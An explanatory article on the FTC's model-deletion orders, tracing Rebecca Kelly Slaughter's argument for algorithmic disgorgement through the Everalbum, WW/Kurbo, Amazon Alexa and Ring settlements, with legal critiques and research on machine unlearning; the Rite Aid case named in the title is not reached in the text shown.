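# FTC model-deletion orders after Everalbum and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter's part in them: WW/Kurbo, Amazon Alexa and Rite Aid

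## What is model deletion, and why did Slaughter argue for it?

Model deletion is a legal requirement that a company destroy models or algorithms it built from data it obtained or used unlawfully. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, has demanded it in a small number of cases since 2019. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, an FTC commissioner from 2018 to 2025, calls the remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Disgorgement is the surrender of gains from wrongdoing, and her main argument is that a model trained on ill-gotten data is one of those gains.

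The FTC required model deletion in two of three later cases on which Slaughter voted. WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to destroy models. In the third case, over the Alexa voice assistant, Amazon could keep using the models it had already built.

### How the FTC decides a case

Congress created the FTC in 1914, and five commissioners run it. The President appoints them, with Senate confirmation, to staggered seven-year terms, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's client note *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). No more than three may come from one party, and the President picks one of the five as chair.

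Most of the FTC's privacy work rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that breaks its promises to users about their data violates this ban. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) also requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data online from a child under 13. The FTC can seek a fine for a first violation of COPPA but generally not for a first violation of Section 5, which explains much of the interest in other remedies.

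Staff lawyers in the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection investigate a company, draft a complaint and, if the company is willing, negotiate a settlement. The commissioners then vote on the whole package, by majority. In an administrative case, one that stays inside the agency, they decide twice. As the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* in the Everalbum case explains, the Commission provisionally accepts the settlement, takes public comments for thirty days, then reviews it again and either withdraws from the settlement or makes the order final.

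Other settlements go through a federal court. The commissioners vote on whether to file a complaint together with a stipulated order, either directly or through the Department of Justice. A stipulated order is a settlement the company agrees to, usually without admitting the allegations, and it binds the company once a court enters it. WW, Amazon and Rite Aid all settled this way.

A yes vote is therefore weak evidence of authorship. Two staff attorneys signed the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum for the agency, and two of their superiors approved it. The five commissioners are named only on the order that the staff then put before them. A commissioner who votes yes may have pressed for a clause for months, or may dislike it but think the rest of the deal worth having, and the tally doesn't show which. Commissioners who want their reasons on record publish a statement,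 alone or with colleagues. So it matters, in each case, whether Slaughter wrote something herself, signed what a colleague had written, or only voted.

Slaughter's time at the agency ended in a constitutional dispute. She took one of the Democratic seats in 2018. President Biden made her acting chair at the end of January 2021, after the Republican chairman, Joe Simons, announced his resignation (Wilson Sonsini, *Acting FTC Chairwoman Slaughter Previews Potential FTC Priorities Under New Administration*, 2021). Lina Khan became chair that June, and Slaughter stayed on as a commissioner. In March 2025 President Trump fired her and Alvaro Bedoya, the other Democrat on the commission. The law at the time allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

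Slaughter sued over her removal, in a case that did not involve model deletion. A district court ordered her reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case itself. On 29 June 2026, it held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the President may remove FTC commissioners at will. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had also concerned an FTC commissioner.

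### From Cambridge Analytica to Everalbum

The FTC used the remedy before Slaughter named it. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested data from about 250,000 to 270,000 users of a Facebook app and, through them, from another 50 to 65 million people, according to Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019). In July 2019 the FTC accepted settlements with the firm's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, and the app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan. The settlements required both men to destroy the data and, as the FTC noted in its later opinion, any algorithms derived from it.

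Cambridge Analytica itself never answered the complaint. It had filed for bankruptcy in 2018, and nobody opposed the FTC staff's motion for a decision without a trial. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019, which all five commissioners supported, required the firm to delete the harvested data and any work product that came from it in whole or in part, "including any algorithms or equations". The order was a weak precedent because no one had argued against the deletion clause and the bankrupt firm had little business left to lose.

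Everalbum was an active business. It ran Ever, an app for storing and organising photos, and sold facial recognition under the brand Paravision to other businesses, including clients in security and air travel. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had deceived users in two ways. It had told users of the mobile app that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, the feature was on by default and could not be turned off. It had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

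The Commission accepted the Everalbum settlement 5–0 in January 2021 and made it final 4–0 that May. Simons was still chairman at the first vote, so a Republican-led Commission had backed the model-deletion clause before Slaughter began to champion it.

The order contains three separate duties to delete:

- Within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
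- Within 90 days, every "face embedding" (a string of numbers that a program computes from a picture of a face) of users who had not expressly consented to it.
- Also within 90 days, all "Affected Work Product", meaning any models or algorithms that the company had developed in whole or in part with biometric information from Ever's users. The same label returns in the WW order.

The third duty is broader than the other two. Everalbum could keep the photos of people who still had accounts and the embeddings of people who agreed. But it had to delete any model trained even partly on Ever users' faces, even if some of those users would have consented. The only exception was for material it had a legal duty to preserve, for instance as evidence in a lawsuit.

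Everalbum's compliance report is public because an advocacy group, the World Privacy Forum, asked for it. The group's article *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* describes how the agency promised to publish the report in response to the group's comments on the settlement. Everalbum renamed itself Paravision in September 2021 and filed the report under that name. The report came a year after the order and covers records up to 5 May 2022. Paravision addressed the deletion clause in one sentence, which said it had submitted written statements, on time, confirming that it had deleted what the three parts of the clause required. The order required the company to swear to those statements under penalty of perjury, but did not provide for an outside inspector to check which models had existed and which had been deleted.

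Elsewhere in the report, Paravision described its business as healthy. It had shut the Ever app in September 2020, before the settlement. It now trained its facial recognition on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees and images bought from suppliers abroad, and it claimed a high place in international accuracy rankings. If that account is right, the company had to delete and replace some models but kept its main line of business.

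### The argument of 2021

Slaughter argued for the remedy on 10 February 2021, in a speech to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Columbia Law School's blog published the text as *Acting FTC Chair Slaughter Speaks on Protecting Privacy and Data Security*. She had been acting chair for a few weeks and was setting out her priorities, the first of which was deterrence. She asked whether the agency was doing all it could to discourage future violations, both by the company it was acting against and by others in the same market, and she pointed out that most of the statutes the FTC enforces give it no power to fine. She also recalled her dissents in the settlements with Facebook, YouTube and Zoom, and explained that in most of her dissents she had wanted stronger relief, through litigation if the company would not agree to it.

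She reasoned by analogy with deceptive sales. When consumers pay for a deceptively marketed product, the FTC routinely makes the seller give up the money, because no one should keep the proceeds of a deception. A company that deceives people about their data may never charge them anything, but it takes their data and so must give that up. It also benefits from what it builds with the data, which in Everalbum's case was facial recognition algorithms. Slaughter concluded that violators should surrender those benefits too.

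She left her audience to work out why deleting the data alone is not enough. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to capture patterns in the examples, and the trained model can then run without those examples. A company that must erase its photos after training therefore still has the model it built from them. If that is the worst penalty it expects, it can collect data unlawfully, train a model, get caught, delete the files and still benefit. Competitors who see this can do the same.

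Slaughter made the argument more fully in August 2021 in *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, 2021), a survey of algorithmic harms published with the Yale Journal of Law & Technology. She is the lead author and writes in the first person, as a commissioner. She calls the remedy "algorithmic disgorgement", having said only "disgorgement" in February. Her premise is that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm it develops with them. She tells firms tempted to gather training data illicitly that it is "not worth it". The argument takes up one paragraph of the discussion of Section 5, in a text of nearly sixty pages.

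The article's antitrust discussion is relevant to the same point, though Slaughter does not connect the two. She writes that companies that accumulate data can use it to train better algorithms, and that this advantage may last so long that newcomers never reach the scale to compete. On that view, a model is a more lasting gain than money because it helps attract more customers and their data.

The article also gives a legal basis for deletion orders, which the speech did not. Slaughter derives the power to order deletion from the Commission's general authority to order relief reasonably tailored to a violation. In a footnote she cites two court decisions to argue that an FTC order may reach beyond the exact conduct that broke the law. One, a 1952 Supreme Court ruling, allows the agency to "close all roads to the prohibited goal". Neither decision is about software or data. The theory was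 plausible, but as of 2021 no judge had ruled on it in a contested case. In the FTC's own two precedents, Cambridge Analytica did not defend itself and Everalbum waived its right to challenge the order in court.

The analogy with money is also imperfect. A refund can match what consumers paid, but if a tenth of the training pictures were unlawful, no one can cut out a tenth of the model, and under the words "in whole or in part" the company forfeits all of it. That can take far more than the wrongdoing brought in, which Slaughter's appeal to deterrence can justify but the idea of disgorgement alone cannot. *Facial Recognition Tech and Biometrics Under Scrutiny at FTC*, an article the law firm Wiley published soon after the Everalbum settlement, observed that such a remedy may burden a company more than a payment would. It also noted that the FTC's power to seek money in similar cases was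 then under challenge at the Supreme Court. In April 2021 the Court ruled against the agency, which made a non-monetary remedy even more useful.

Slaughter's 2021 argument also covers only deletion based on how a company got its data. The legal article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* calls this the data-based form of the remedy and separates it from a use-based form, which addresses harm from a model in use and resembles a product recall. This limit matters for Rite Aid, where the harm lay largely in how the stores used facial recognition.

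Neither the speech nor the article offers evidence on whether deletion deters anyone, and little existed at the time, since the only examples were one bankrupt firm and one small app developer. Digiday, a trade publication, did report that lawyers with technology clients had taken notice of Slaughter's position.

Rohit Chopra, the other Democrat on the Commission, had argued for model deletion a month before Slaughter's speech. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, dated 8 January, Chopra (2021) welcomed the Everalbum settlement because it made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He called this "an important course correction" from the Commission's 2019 settlements with Google and YouTube over children's data, and with Facebook over facial recognition among other things. Those settlements had let the companies keep technologies that they had improved with the data. The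 Commission approved both by three votes to two, with Chopra and Slaughter voting against.

Chopra was more explicit than Slaughter about the harm of letting a company keep its algorithms, since he could point to cases where the Commission had done so. He was also less satisfied with the Everalbum settlement, in which the company paid no penalty. He blamed the commissioners, who had never turned their settled view of such deceptions into a formal rule. Without one, the FTC could not seek fines for a first offence. He thought the agency should use deletion alongside fines, damages and state privacy laws. Khan, who chaired the Commission when the WW, Alexa and Rite Aid settlements came before it, had earlier worked as Chopra's legal adviser.

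## What did WW and Kurbo have to destroy?

The case over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, produced the first model-deletion order of Khan's time as chair. WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo, Inc. had to destroy the records of children under 13 whose parents had not consented, along with any model they had built from children's data. The government did not name such a model in its complaint or its announcement of the settlement, so the companies may have had no model to destroy.

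### The allegations

Kurbo launched in April 2014. WW bought the company in August 2018 and relaunched the service a year later as Kurbo by WW, for ages 8 to 17. Children logged their meals, exercise and weight, and the app sorted foods into red, yellow and green. The app was free, and families could pay for coaching.

The U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) for the FTC on 16 February. The complaint reports more than 279,500 users up to February 2020, of whom at least 18,600 had an age under 13 on their accounts. The true number of users under 13 was probably higher, since that count leaves out any child who gave a false age and never corrected it.

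The government argued that the sign-up screen encouraged children to give false ages. Until at least September 2019, users could sign up as a parent or choose an option that began "I am at least 13". A younger child who chose the second option and entered a matching birth date got an account without involving a parent. The FTC's business blog compared this to a sign limiting a playground to parents and children 13 and over. Hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show that they were under 13, and Kurbo let them keep using the service until FTC staff contacted the company.

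Before November 2019, Kurbo gave parents no notice of what it collected. Users could see the first notice only by opening one of a series of links, and they didn't have to open any of them. A few months later, users had to tick a box to agree, but until August 2021 Kurbo did nothing to check that the person ticking it was a parent. Until that month, it also kept children's records indefinitely unless a parent asked Kurbo to delete them. It then limited storage to three years, whether or not the child still used the account.

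Kurbo denied breaking the law. Its general counsel, Michael Colosi, said in CBS News' *Weight Watchers diet app collected data on kids as young as 8* that Kurbo had never aimed advertising at children, sold their data or "otherwise monetize[d] its users". (He presumably meant their data, since Kurbo charged for coaching.) He added that no parent or child had complained about misuse, and that the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing.

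### The order

The court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022, and the companies had to pay a $1.5 million penalty, or about $81 for each of the 18,600 children. The legal maximum was $43,792 per violation, so even one violation per child would have allowed a theoretical total of more than $800 million. Slaughter had argued for deletion partly because the FTC so often has no power to fine, but in this case it had that power and settled for a small sum.

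The law firm Wiley quotes the main deletion terms in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). Within 30 days, the companies had to destroy all personal information from accounts for which they had not directly notified a parent and received verifiable consent. Within 90 days, by 1 June, they had to delete any "Affected Work Product" and confirm the deletion to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order defines Affected Work Product as models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" personal information that Kurbo collected from children.

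From then on, the companies could keep a child's data for no more than a year after the child last logged food, weight or activity, and they had to publish their retention schedule. According to an analysis on JD Supra, the duty to delete models had an exception for material that the companies had to keep for reasons such as other legal obligations.

If a mother agreed in March 2022 that Kurbo could keep her son's weight log, Kurbo could keep the log but would still have to destroy any model trained on it, because the order's definition of Affected Work Product has no exception for data with consent. The FTC's press release described the clause more narrowly than the order's wording, as covering work product that used illegally collected data. A year later, in *United States v. Edmodo, LLC*, a case about an education platform, the agency limited Affected Work Product to models built with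 data collected without the consent of a parent or the authorization of a school.

The definition covered only data from children under 13, so WW could keep a model built solely from teenagers' logs. But if WW had trained a program on all its users' logs to predict who was about to give up the diet, it would have had to destroy the whole program. Known under-13s made up about 7 percent of those users, and the definition included anything built even "in part" from their data.

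Commentators noticed the clause mainly because the case was brought under COPPA, the children's privacy law. The Future of Privacy Forum, the think tank that had hosted Slaughter's 2021 speech, pointed out in *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* that the FTC had never before imposed it in a children's privacy case. Wilson Sonsini's *FTC Settles with Weight Watchers in First Children's Privacy Case Requiring Deletion of Algorithms* (2022) explains that earlier COPPA orders, such as the 2019 one against Google over YouTube, had forbidden companies to benefit from data they had collected unlawfully. Whether using a model trained on that data counts as a benefit is open to argument, and a company could keep the model while it argued that it doesn't. An explicit duty to delete the model settles the question.

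### Was there a model to delete?

The complaint has a single count, for violating the COPPA rule by failing to notify parents or get their consent and by keeping children's data too long. The government asked the court for civil penalties, an injunction against future violations, its costs and any other relief the court thought proper. The complaint does not contain the words "model" or "algorithm", and the requirements to delete models and data appear only in the settlement.

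Nothing in the complaint suggests that Kurbo trained anything. The company made calculations with children's data, such as each child's body mass index, but the formula for that is standard, and a company doesn't develop it from its customers' records.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* criticizes the order mainly on the grounds that the FTC had not accused Kurbo of training algorithms on the data or of using algorithms improperly. Nor had anybody identified any affected work product. In Everalbum, by contrast, the facial recognition models were central to the case. The firm concluded that the agency might now demand deletion as a standard term, even when the violation had nothing to do with algorithms.

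That reading seems right. If WW had no such model, it only had to swear to one sentence to satisfy the clause, and had little to complain of. If it did have one, Slaughter's argument for deletion applied, whether or not the FTC had alleged anything about the model. The clause therefore works as a precaution. But because WW may have had nothing to delete, its case is weak evidence that the remedy takes anything valuable away from anyone.

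Checking compliance would also have been hard. Kate Kaye, a journalist who covered the case, said in Marketplace's *What does it mean to "destroy" an algorithm?* (2022) that companies copy data across many systems, and that switching a model off is not the same as deleting it. She did not know how the FTC could tell the difference, beyond reading the reports that the company sends in. She also pointed out that a company can rebuild a deleted model with properly obtained data. This is consistent with Slaughter's theory, since she objected to the source of the data, not to the product.

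### The objection about proportion

The fullest criticism of the remedy came later, in law professor Wilf-Townsend's *The Deletion Remedy* (2025). He calls the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording a "no bad bytes" rule and objects that it ignores what the company knew at the time and how useful the model is to other people.

Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion is not disgorgement as courts understand it. A court that orders disgorgement normally takes the net profit attributable to the wrong, and much of the legal doctrine concerns how to calculate it. Model deletion skips this step. His example is Shakespeare, whose complete works come to about 1.2 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion. If using Shakespeare had been unlawful, the entire model would have to be deleted because of about one part in eleven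 million of its training data, even though it would write software just as well if it had been trained without his works.

He accepts that the FTC's actual cases were plausibly proportionate, and he expects trouble mainly as models and datasets grow. He proposes that courts first ask how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. If little of it does, they could still order deletion after weighing the company's culpability, the hardship to each side and the public, and the alternatives.

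Nobody can fully apply that test to WW without knowing what the company had built, but parts of the answer are fairly clear. The government had a strong case on culpability because Kurbo designed the service for children, asked their ages and kept serving users who had corrected theirs to under 13. The youngest users made up 7 percent of the total, but in an app for children as young as eight, their records might be worth more than that share suggests, since teenagers' logs are a poor substitute.

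Kaminski's *AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls* (2025), published in the online law journal Jotwell as a review of Wilf-Townsend's article, raises a problem with the test. One attraction of deletion is that nobody has to put a price on a privacy violation or a dataset. If a court must first work out how much of a model's value came from the unlawful part, it has to do that kind of pricing after all, and the remedy may lose much of its convenience.

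Defenders of the remedy consider its severity useful. Wilf-Townsend quotes *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (2024), in which the lawyers Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters argue that the threat of deletion discourages companies from gathering data indiscriminately, gives them a reason to keep track of what is in their datasets, and "levels the playing field for law enforcement". Discussing the FTC's later settlements with Amazon, Winters, who worked for the advocacy group EPIC, told CyberScoop that if a company can't trace which data went into which model, the agency is unlikely to be charitable, and the company may end up deleting more than it otherwise would have.

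That is a good answer for a company like WW, which asked users for their ages and so could have kept the under-13s' data out of any training without losing anything else. It is a weaker answer for a company that trains on billions of documents and later learns that a few were off limits. With good records, that company would know which models to delete, but it would still have to delete them whole.

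### The dispute over legal authority

No statute or regulation specifically provides for model deletion, and when Wilf-Townsend published his article in 2025, no court had ruled on it. The main legal doubt comes from *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in April 2021. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for a permanent injunction, and for years the FTC had also used it to recover money. The Court held that the section does not authorize monetary relief such as restitution or disgorgement. *The FTC's Punctuated Equilibrium* ranks the power the agency lost among its most potent and most frequently used.

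The WW complaint relied partly on section 13(b), so "algorithmic disgorgement" is an awkward name for deletion. If deletion is a kind of disgorgement, a company could argue that *AMG* rules it out.

Wilf-Townsend thinks the argument fails. Deletion takes no money, and it stops a company from using a model in future instead of recovering past profits. The Court expressly left section 13(b) available for forward-looking orders. Kaminski notes that the remedy may therefore survive because it isn't actually disgorgement, despite being called that.

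Defenders who won that way could not rely only on Slaughter's simplest justification, that a wrongdoer should surrender its gains. A court deciding on an injunction would also weigh the interests of both sides and the public, and would ask what good destroying this particular model would do. Slaughter's 2021 article doesn't help with this, because the authority it cites is the Commission's power to frame its own orders, and the WW order came from a court.

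In WW, the FTC also had an argument that it would have lacked in an ordinary deception case like Everalbum. Kurbo had allegedly broken a formal rule, and section 19 of the FTC Act lets a court grant whatever relief it finds necessary to redress consumer injury from a rule violation. But the complaint's examples of relief are refunds and damages, and it isn't obvious that deleting a program redresses an injury to a child who logged meals.

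The parties litigated none of these theories. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2022), filed the same day as the complaint, stated that both sides had resolved everything and asked the court to enter the order. Nobody argued that the deletion clause went too far, so the court's approval is weak evidence that the FTC could have won the clause in a contested case.

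### Slaughter's vote

The FTC reported a 5–0 vote, although only four commissioners were in office when the government filed the case. Chopra's departure to run the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had left the commission evenly split between the parties (MacLeod, McDowell and Wietelman, 2021, *Chopra Confirmed as Next CFPB Director; Departure Leaves FTC Evenly Divided*). The Senate did not confirm his successor, Bedoya, until May 2022.

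The fifth vote was almost certainly Chopra's. According to a senator's statement on Vote Smart, Chopra's last day was 8 October 2021, and the FTC read its rules as allowing a departing commissioner's votes to remain valid for up to 60 days. He cast 20 votes by email that day, according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP moves to stop 'zombie votes' at Democratic FTC*. The voting would therefore have ended by early December 2021. The complaint also describes changes Kurbo made in August 2021, so the commissioners probably voted between August and December, several months before the public heard of the case. Such gaps are not unusual at the FTC, according to a JD Supra article about Chopra's leftover votes.

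If so, Slaughter voted on WW within a few months of publishing her argument for algorithmic disgorgement. (Wilf-Townsend mistakenly places her article after the WW settlement.) The two Republicans, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, also voted yes, so her vote did not set her apart. The FTC's announcement records a vote to refer the complaint to the Justice Department but does not mention the order. Since commissioners normally consider the complaint and order together, she probably approved the deletion clause too.

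Khan spoke for the agency. The press release quotes her on the companies' duty to "destroy any algorithms derived from" the data, and mentions no separate statement by Slaughter or any other commissioner. Marketplace's report on the case quoted Slaughter's article from the year before in support of the remedy. In June 2022 Slaughter issued a statement of her general views on AI tools and data minimization (collecting and keeping only the data that a service needs), but she did not comment on Kurbo in it.

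Kaminski credits both Slaughter and Chopra with promoting the remedy inside the agency, and suggests that they may have been building a replacement for the powers the agency was losing in court. The dates only partly support this, because both had made their case by February 2021, two months before the Supreme Court decided *AMG*, though the challenge was already before the Court. *AMG* also did not affect the FTC's power to fine companies under COPPA, so in WW the agency added deletion to a penalty it could still collect.

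## Did the Alexa order make Amazon delete any model?

The order over Amazon's Alexa voice assistant did not make the company delete any model. It required Amazon to delete certain recordings, transcripts and location data, but expressly allowed it to keep using whatever it had already built from them. Kurbo may never have had a model to delete, but Amazon certainly had models and, according to the FTC, had improved them with children's voices.

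### The allegations and Amazon's denial

The Justice Department filed the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) on 31 May. Alexa answers spoken requests through Amazon's Echo speakers, and the company had sold well over 100 million of them. Alexa saves each request as both an audio file and a written transcript. Amazon launched a children's version in May 2018, and more than 800,000 children under 13 eventually had their own profiles.

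By default, Amazon kept the recordings forever, even after a child had stopped using Alexa. Amazon said it kept them to respond to commands, to let parents review what their children had said, and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The government responded that Alexa needs a recording for only a few seconds to respond to a request, and that neither of the other purposes justifies keeping it forever.

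Until mid-2019, when parents asked Amazon to delete the recordings, it deleted only the audio and kept the transcripts in other data stores, where it could still use them to improve its products. The play button and the text both disappeared from the parent's screen, suggesting that Amazon had deleted the audio and the transcript. Amazon also failed to delete some location data from the Alexa phone app when users asked. It discovered this problem in February 2018, wrongly treated it as fixed that October, and was still finding new errors in early 2022.

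Children's speech differs from adults', so recordings of children were useful for teaching Alexa to understand other children. The complaint alleges that Amazon used both audio and transcripts to refine Alexa's speech recognition and language processing. The government had made no similar allegation in WW.

The complaint has four counts: two for deceiving users about deletion, one for unfair privacy practices and one for violating COPPA. The government objected to how long Amazon kept children's recordings and how it handled parents' requests to delete them. It did not allege in any count that Amazon recorded children without their parents' consent.

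Amazon denied breaking the law. In a statement on its website, it said it required verifiable parental consent before a child could use the service and had shared its approach to COPPA with the FTC before launch. It defended keeping recordings until parents chose to delete them. A spokesperson called the changes to Alexa "a small modification to our already strong practices", according to the Fortune article *Amazon's Ring and Alexa privacy charges include lessons* (Meyer, 2023).

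### What the order says about models

On 19 July 2023, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington signed the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief*. It required Amazon to pay a $25 million penalty, or about $31 for each child's profile. Amazon has annual revenue above $380 billion and takes in $25 million roughly every 35 minutes.

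Amazon also had six months to set up a process for finding children's profiles that nobody had used for 18 months or more. Once it finds one, it has 90 days to delete the child's personal information, unless the parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again. Amazon must also delete voice and location data when a user asks, and a child's personal information when a parent asks.

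Under Section III.C of the order, once Amazon has processed a deletion, it may not use the deleted information to create or improve any "Data Product". The order defines that term as any model, derived data or other tool developed using the covered voice, location or children's data. The order allows Amazon to keep using any Data Product it had already made when it processed the deletion.

The WW order defined Affected Work Product broadly, which increased what WW had to destroy. The Alexa order's definition of Data Product is at least as broad, since it also includes services that the data improved. But this breadth partly helps Amazon, because the company may keep using any Data Product that existed before the deletion.

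Suppose a girl asks Alexa for a story in January. Amazon trains a speech model on her recording, among many others, in March, and her father deletes the recording in June. Under the Alexa order, Amazon must delete the audio and the transcript, and it can't use either to train another model in September. It can keep the March model and sell products that run on it. It can probably also use the March model as the starting point for the September model, because that would reuse a Data Product and not the recording.

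A clause like WW's would require Amazon to destroy the March model regardless of what the father decided about the recording, because Amazon developed the model partly with a child's data.

Section III.C forbids Amazon to train on a recording it has already deleted, which matters only if a copy survives somewhere. The FTC said this had happened with the transcripts and the location data. The section is therefore a safeguard against failed deletions, and it does nothing about the benefit Amazon had already gained.

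The cut-off date makes the clause even more generous to Amazon. Amazon may use a model if it built the model before it processed the deletion, even if the parent had already asked for the deletion. If a mother asked Amazon to delete her son's recordings in 2018, and Amazon kept the transcripts, trained a model on them in early 2019 and erased them years later, the order does not stop it from using that model. Slaughter's argument for taking the model is strongest in this case, because by 2019 Amazon had no right to the data.

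(Section III.C contains a mistake. It refers to deletions under "IV(A) and IV(B)", but those provisions are about public notices, and the duties to delete on request are in III(A) and III(B). A court would almost certainly read it as the parties intended.)

The FTC's published materials on the case do not explain why it accepted these terms. One possible reason is that Amazon had consent to collect the recordings, so much of the training took place while it was entitled to hold them. Another is that a clause like WW's could have required Amazon to delete the main speech recognition system behind 100 million devices, if training on a single child's recording were enough to require deletion. Amazon would have had good reason to fight that in court, where the FTC's authority to demand model deletion was untested.

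### What remains after a recording is gone

Deleting a recording does not undo the changes it made to a model during training. Researchers can measure what remains in a speech model. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a speech recognition model trained on recordings of 100 people reading English aloud with a second model trained on only 95 of them. The researchers played both models new sentences from the other five people. A simple classifier used each model's internal values to guess whether the speaker had been part of the training data.

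At one middle layer, the classifier was right 75 percent of the time for the model trained on all 100 people and 52 percent of the time, about chance, for the other model. Neither model's training data included these particular sentences, so the first model had retained a trace of the five voices rather than of specific recordings.

The first model also transcribed the five speakers more accurately, with 8.9 errors per hundred words against 11.1 for the model that had not trained on their voices. It was no better with strangers, but five extra voices are very few. Amazon had recordings from hundreds of thousands of children, so any one child probably affected Alexa much less than each speaker affected the model in this small experiment.

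The reliable way to remove the influence of some data from a model is to discard the model and train a new one without that data. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) calls retraining the gold standard but impractical for large models or frequent requests. Alexa involves both, so Amazon could not retrain its speech models every time a parent deleted a recording, though it could leave deleted recordings out of the next model it planned to train anyway.

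Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result with less computation, by adjusting the existing model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard definition, which compares the adjusted model with one retrained without the data. Training involves some randomness, so each method could produce a range of models. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces one of them must be close to the probability that retraining does. The two probabilities may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. If both ε and δ are zero, nobody can tell from the resulting model which method was used.

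Ok and colleagues tested seven ways of making their model forget the five speakers. Training it further on the other 95 did not remove the trace. Two methods damaged the model so badly that it got almost every word from the five speakers wrong. The researchers' own method worked best overall. Averaged over the model's internal values, the classifier's score fell from 60.1 to 52.6 percent, almost exactly the retrained model's 52.7. But the adjusted model still made fewer errors with the five speakers than the retrained one, 9.6 per hundred words against 11.1. With so few speakers, that may be chance. If it isn't, the method hid who had been in the training data, but the model kept some of the accuracy it had gained from them.

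Triantafillou and colleagues point out that unlearning aims to remove only what a model learned *because* it trained on the deleted examples. Even if Amazon retrained the March model without the girl's recording, the new model would still learn from thousands of other children asking for stories, and it would probably understand her nearly as well. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) found that when many similar examples stay in the training data, most unlearning methods and retraining from scratch both fail to remove all the influence of the deleted ones.

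This limited aim has an advantage as a legal remedy because the difference between a model trained with the unlawful data and one trained without it is close to what courts mean by the gain from a wrong. Wilf-Townsend complains that model deletion is ordered without regard to that gain. A court could in principle order a company to unlearn the data, which would take more from the company than the Alexa order did and less than the WW order. The Alexa order did not require unlearning, and in 2023 few people would have trusted the methods at Amazon's scale.

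Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that even effective unlearning can't undo unlawful training, because the company already broke the law when it copied the data and trained on them. They argue that a court may sometimes have to take the model itself. They are writing mainly about copyright, where the copying itself may be illegal. Their reasoning also applies to the transcripts that Amazon kept against parents' wishes, but less easily to recordings that it used with consent and deleted on request.

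### Ring, the other Amazon order

Much of the confusion about Alexa comes from a case the FTC announced the same day against Ring, a home security camera company that Amazon bought in 2018. The FTC accused Ring of letting any employee or contractor watch customers' private videos, and of using the videos to train algorithms without consent. One employee watched thousands of recordings of women from cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms.

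Ring did have to delete models. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023), entered on 16 June, gave the company 30 days to destroy videos it had collected before March 2018 that its staff had reviewed and annotated for research, and 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part from that work. Ring also paid $5.8 million for refunds.

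Ring's order was more lenient than WW's in two ways. It covered only models that Ring had identified, or could reasonably identify, as coming from the videos. Ring could also keep a model if deletion was "technically infeasible", provided its chief executive named the model and explained the reason in a sworn statement. Poor records might therefore reduce what a company had to delete under Ring's order, whereas Winters had warned that companies unable to trace their data might have to delete more.

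Ring's models were also old. By June 2023 it had had more than five years to replace anything it had built from videos collected before March 2018, so deleting the models may have had little effect on its business. The Alexa models were the basis of a current product. That may explain why the FTC got model deletion from Ring and not from Alexa, although the cases also differed legally, because Ring's alleged offence included the training itself.

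Coverage often merged the Alexa and Ring cases. Meyer correctly described the Alexa terms as a ban on using the data for training, but then called Amazon the best-known target of an "algorithmic-destruction order". That is true of Amazon as Ring's owner, but a reader could easily conclude that Amazon had to delete Alexa's algorithms. Meyer then wrote that Amazon had not addressed having to "retrain or delete its algorithms", without specifying which ones.

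The FTC's own publicity encouraged the mistake. An FTC business blog post listed Alexa with Ring, Kurbo, Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum as cases in which companies had to "delete or refrain from generating" data products. Only the words "refrain from generating" apply to Alexa. The post also warned that companies that misuse data "may well pay with" their data product, but Amazon did not have to give one up over Alexa. The FTC's press release reported the ban on training but left out the sentence that protects existing models.

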